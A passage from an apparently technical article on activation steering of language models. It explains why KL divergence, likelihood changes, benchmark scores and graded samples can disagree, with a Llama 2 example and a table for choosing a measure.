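| Answer | Unsteered probability | Steered probability | D, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.495 | 0.505 | +0.02 |
| No | 0.505 | 0.495 | −0.02 |

The KL divergence is only 0.0002 nats, but with greedy decoding the answer changes from "No" to "Yes". A benchmark would record this as a right answer becoming wrong, or the reverse. If the model samples its answers instead, the change affects only one answer in a hundred. The PopQA results are consistent with this. When Sadeghi and Becker increased the strength of a random direction, it too changed the models' uncertain answers far more often than their confident ones.

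Conversely, a large likelihood change can leave the output unchanged. Suppose the unsteered model gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability of 0.95, and steering lowers this to 0.86. Each token's log-probability falls by 0.10 nats and the whole answer's by 19.9 nats, which makes the answer about 400 million times less probable. Yet each token is still by far the most probable at its position, so greedy decoding produces the same answer. Sampled answers would differ more often, though perhaps only in wording.

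In the 2024 study of answer pairs, the researchers steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards short-term thinking and asked whether it would like a new car now or a better one in a year. The steered model wrote that it would prefer the "latter" option, although "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 39% at that word. Without steering, "immediate" had a probability of at most 0.4%, so steering raised its log-probability by at least 4.5 nats. With steering, "immediate", "shorter" and "short" had a combined probability of 55%. To a judge who read only this answer, the steering would seem to have failed, and the judge could not know that another random draw could easily have produced the opposite answer.

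### Choosing a measure

| Question | Suitable measure | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Which existing texts did steering make less probable? | Likelihood change of each text | Have the steered model write similar texts before calling a loss harmful |
| Which vector achieves the most for a given disturbance? | Intended effect at equal K | Measure K on task prompts as well as neutral text |
| Which sparse autoencoder features are worth trying first? | Predicted stability and collateral count | Fit the predictions to the model in use |
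| Has the model lost knowledge or a skill? | Benchmark score | Check for a bias towards one answer letter |
| Does a vector promote good answers or suppress bad ones? | Likelihood changes of answer pairs | Report the two groups separately |
| Has the tone or coherence of the output changed? | Graded samples of steered text | Use the same judge throughout and have people check some of its scores |

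Scoring a large corpus takes little compute, while judging new text is slow, so likelihood changes can be used to choose which topics to test with graded samples. If steering makes Dutch news less probable, for example, it helps to ask questions in Dutch, sample several answers to each, and have a Dutch speaker compare them with the unsteered model's answers. The samples should use the same decoding settings as the finished product, since greedy decoding can hide a change that users would see with sampling.
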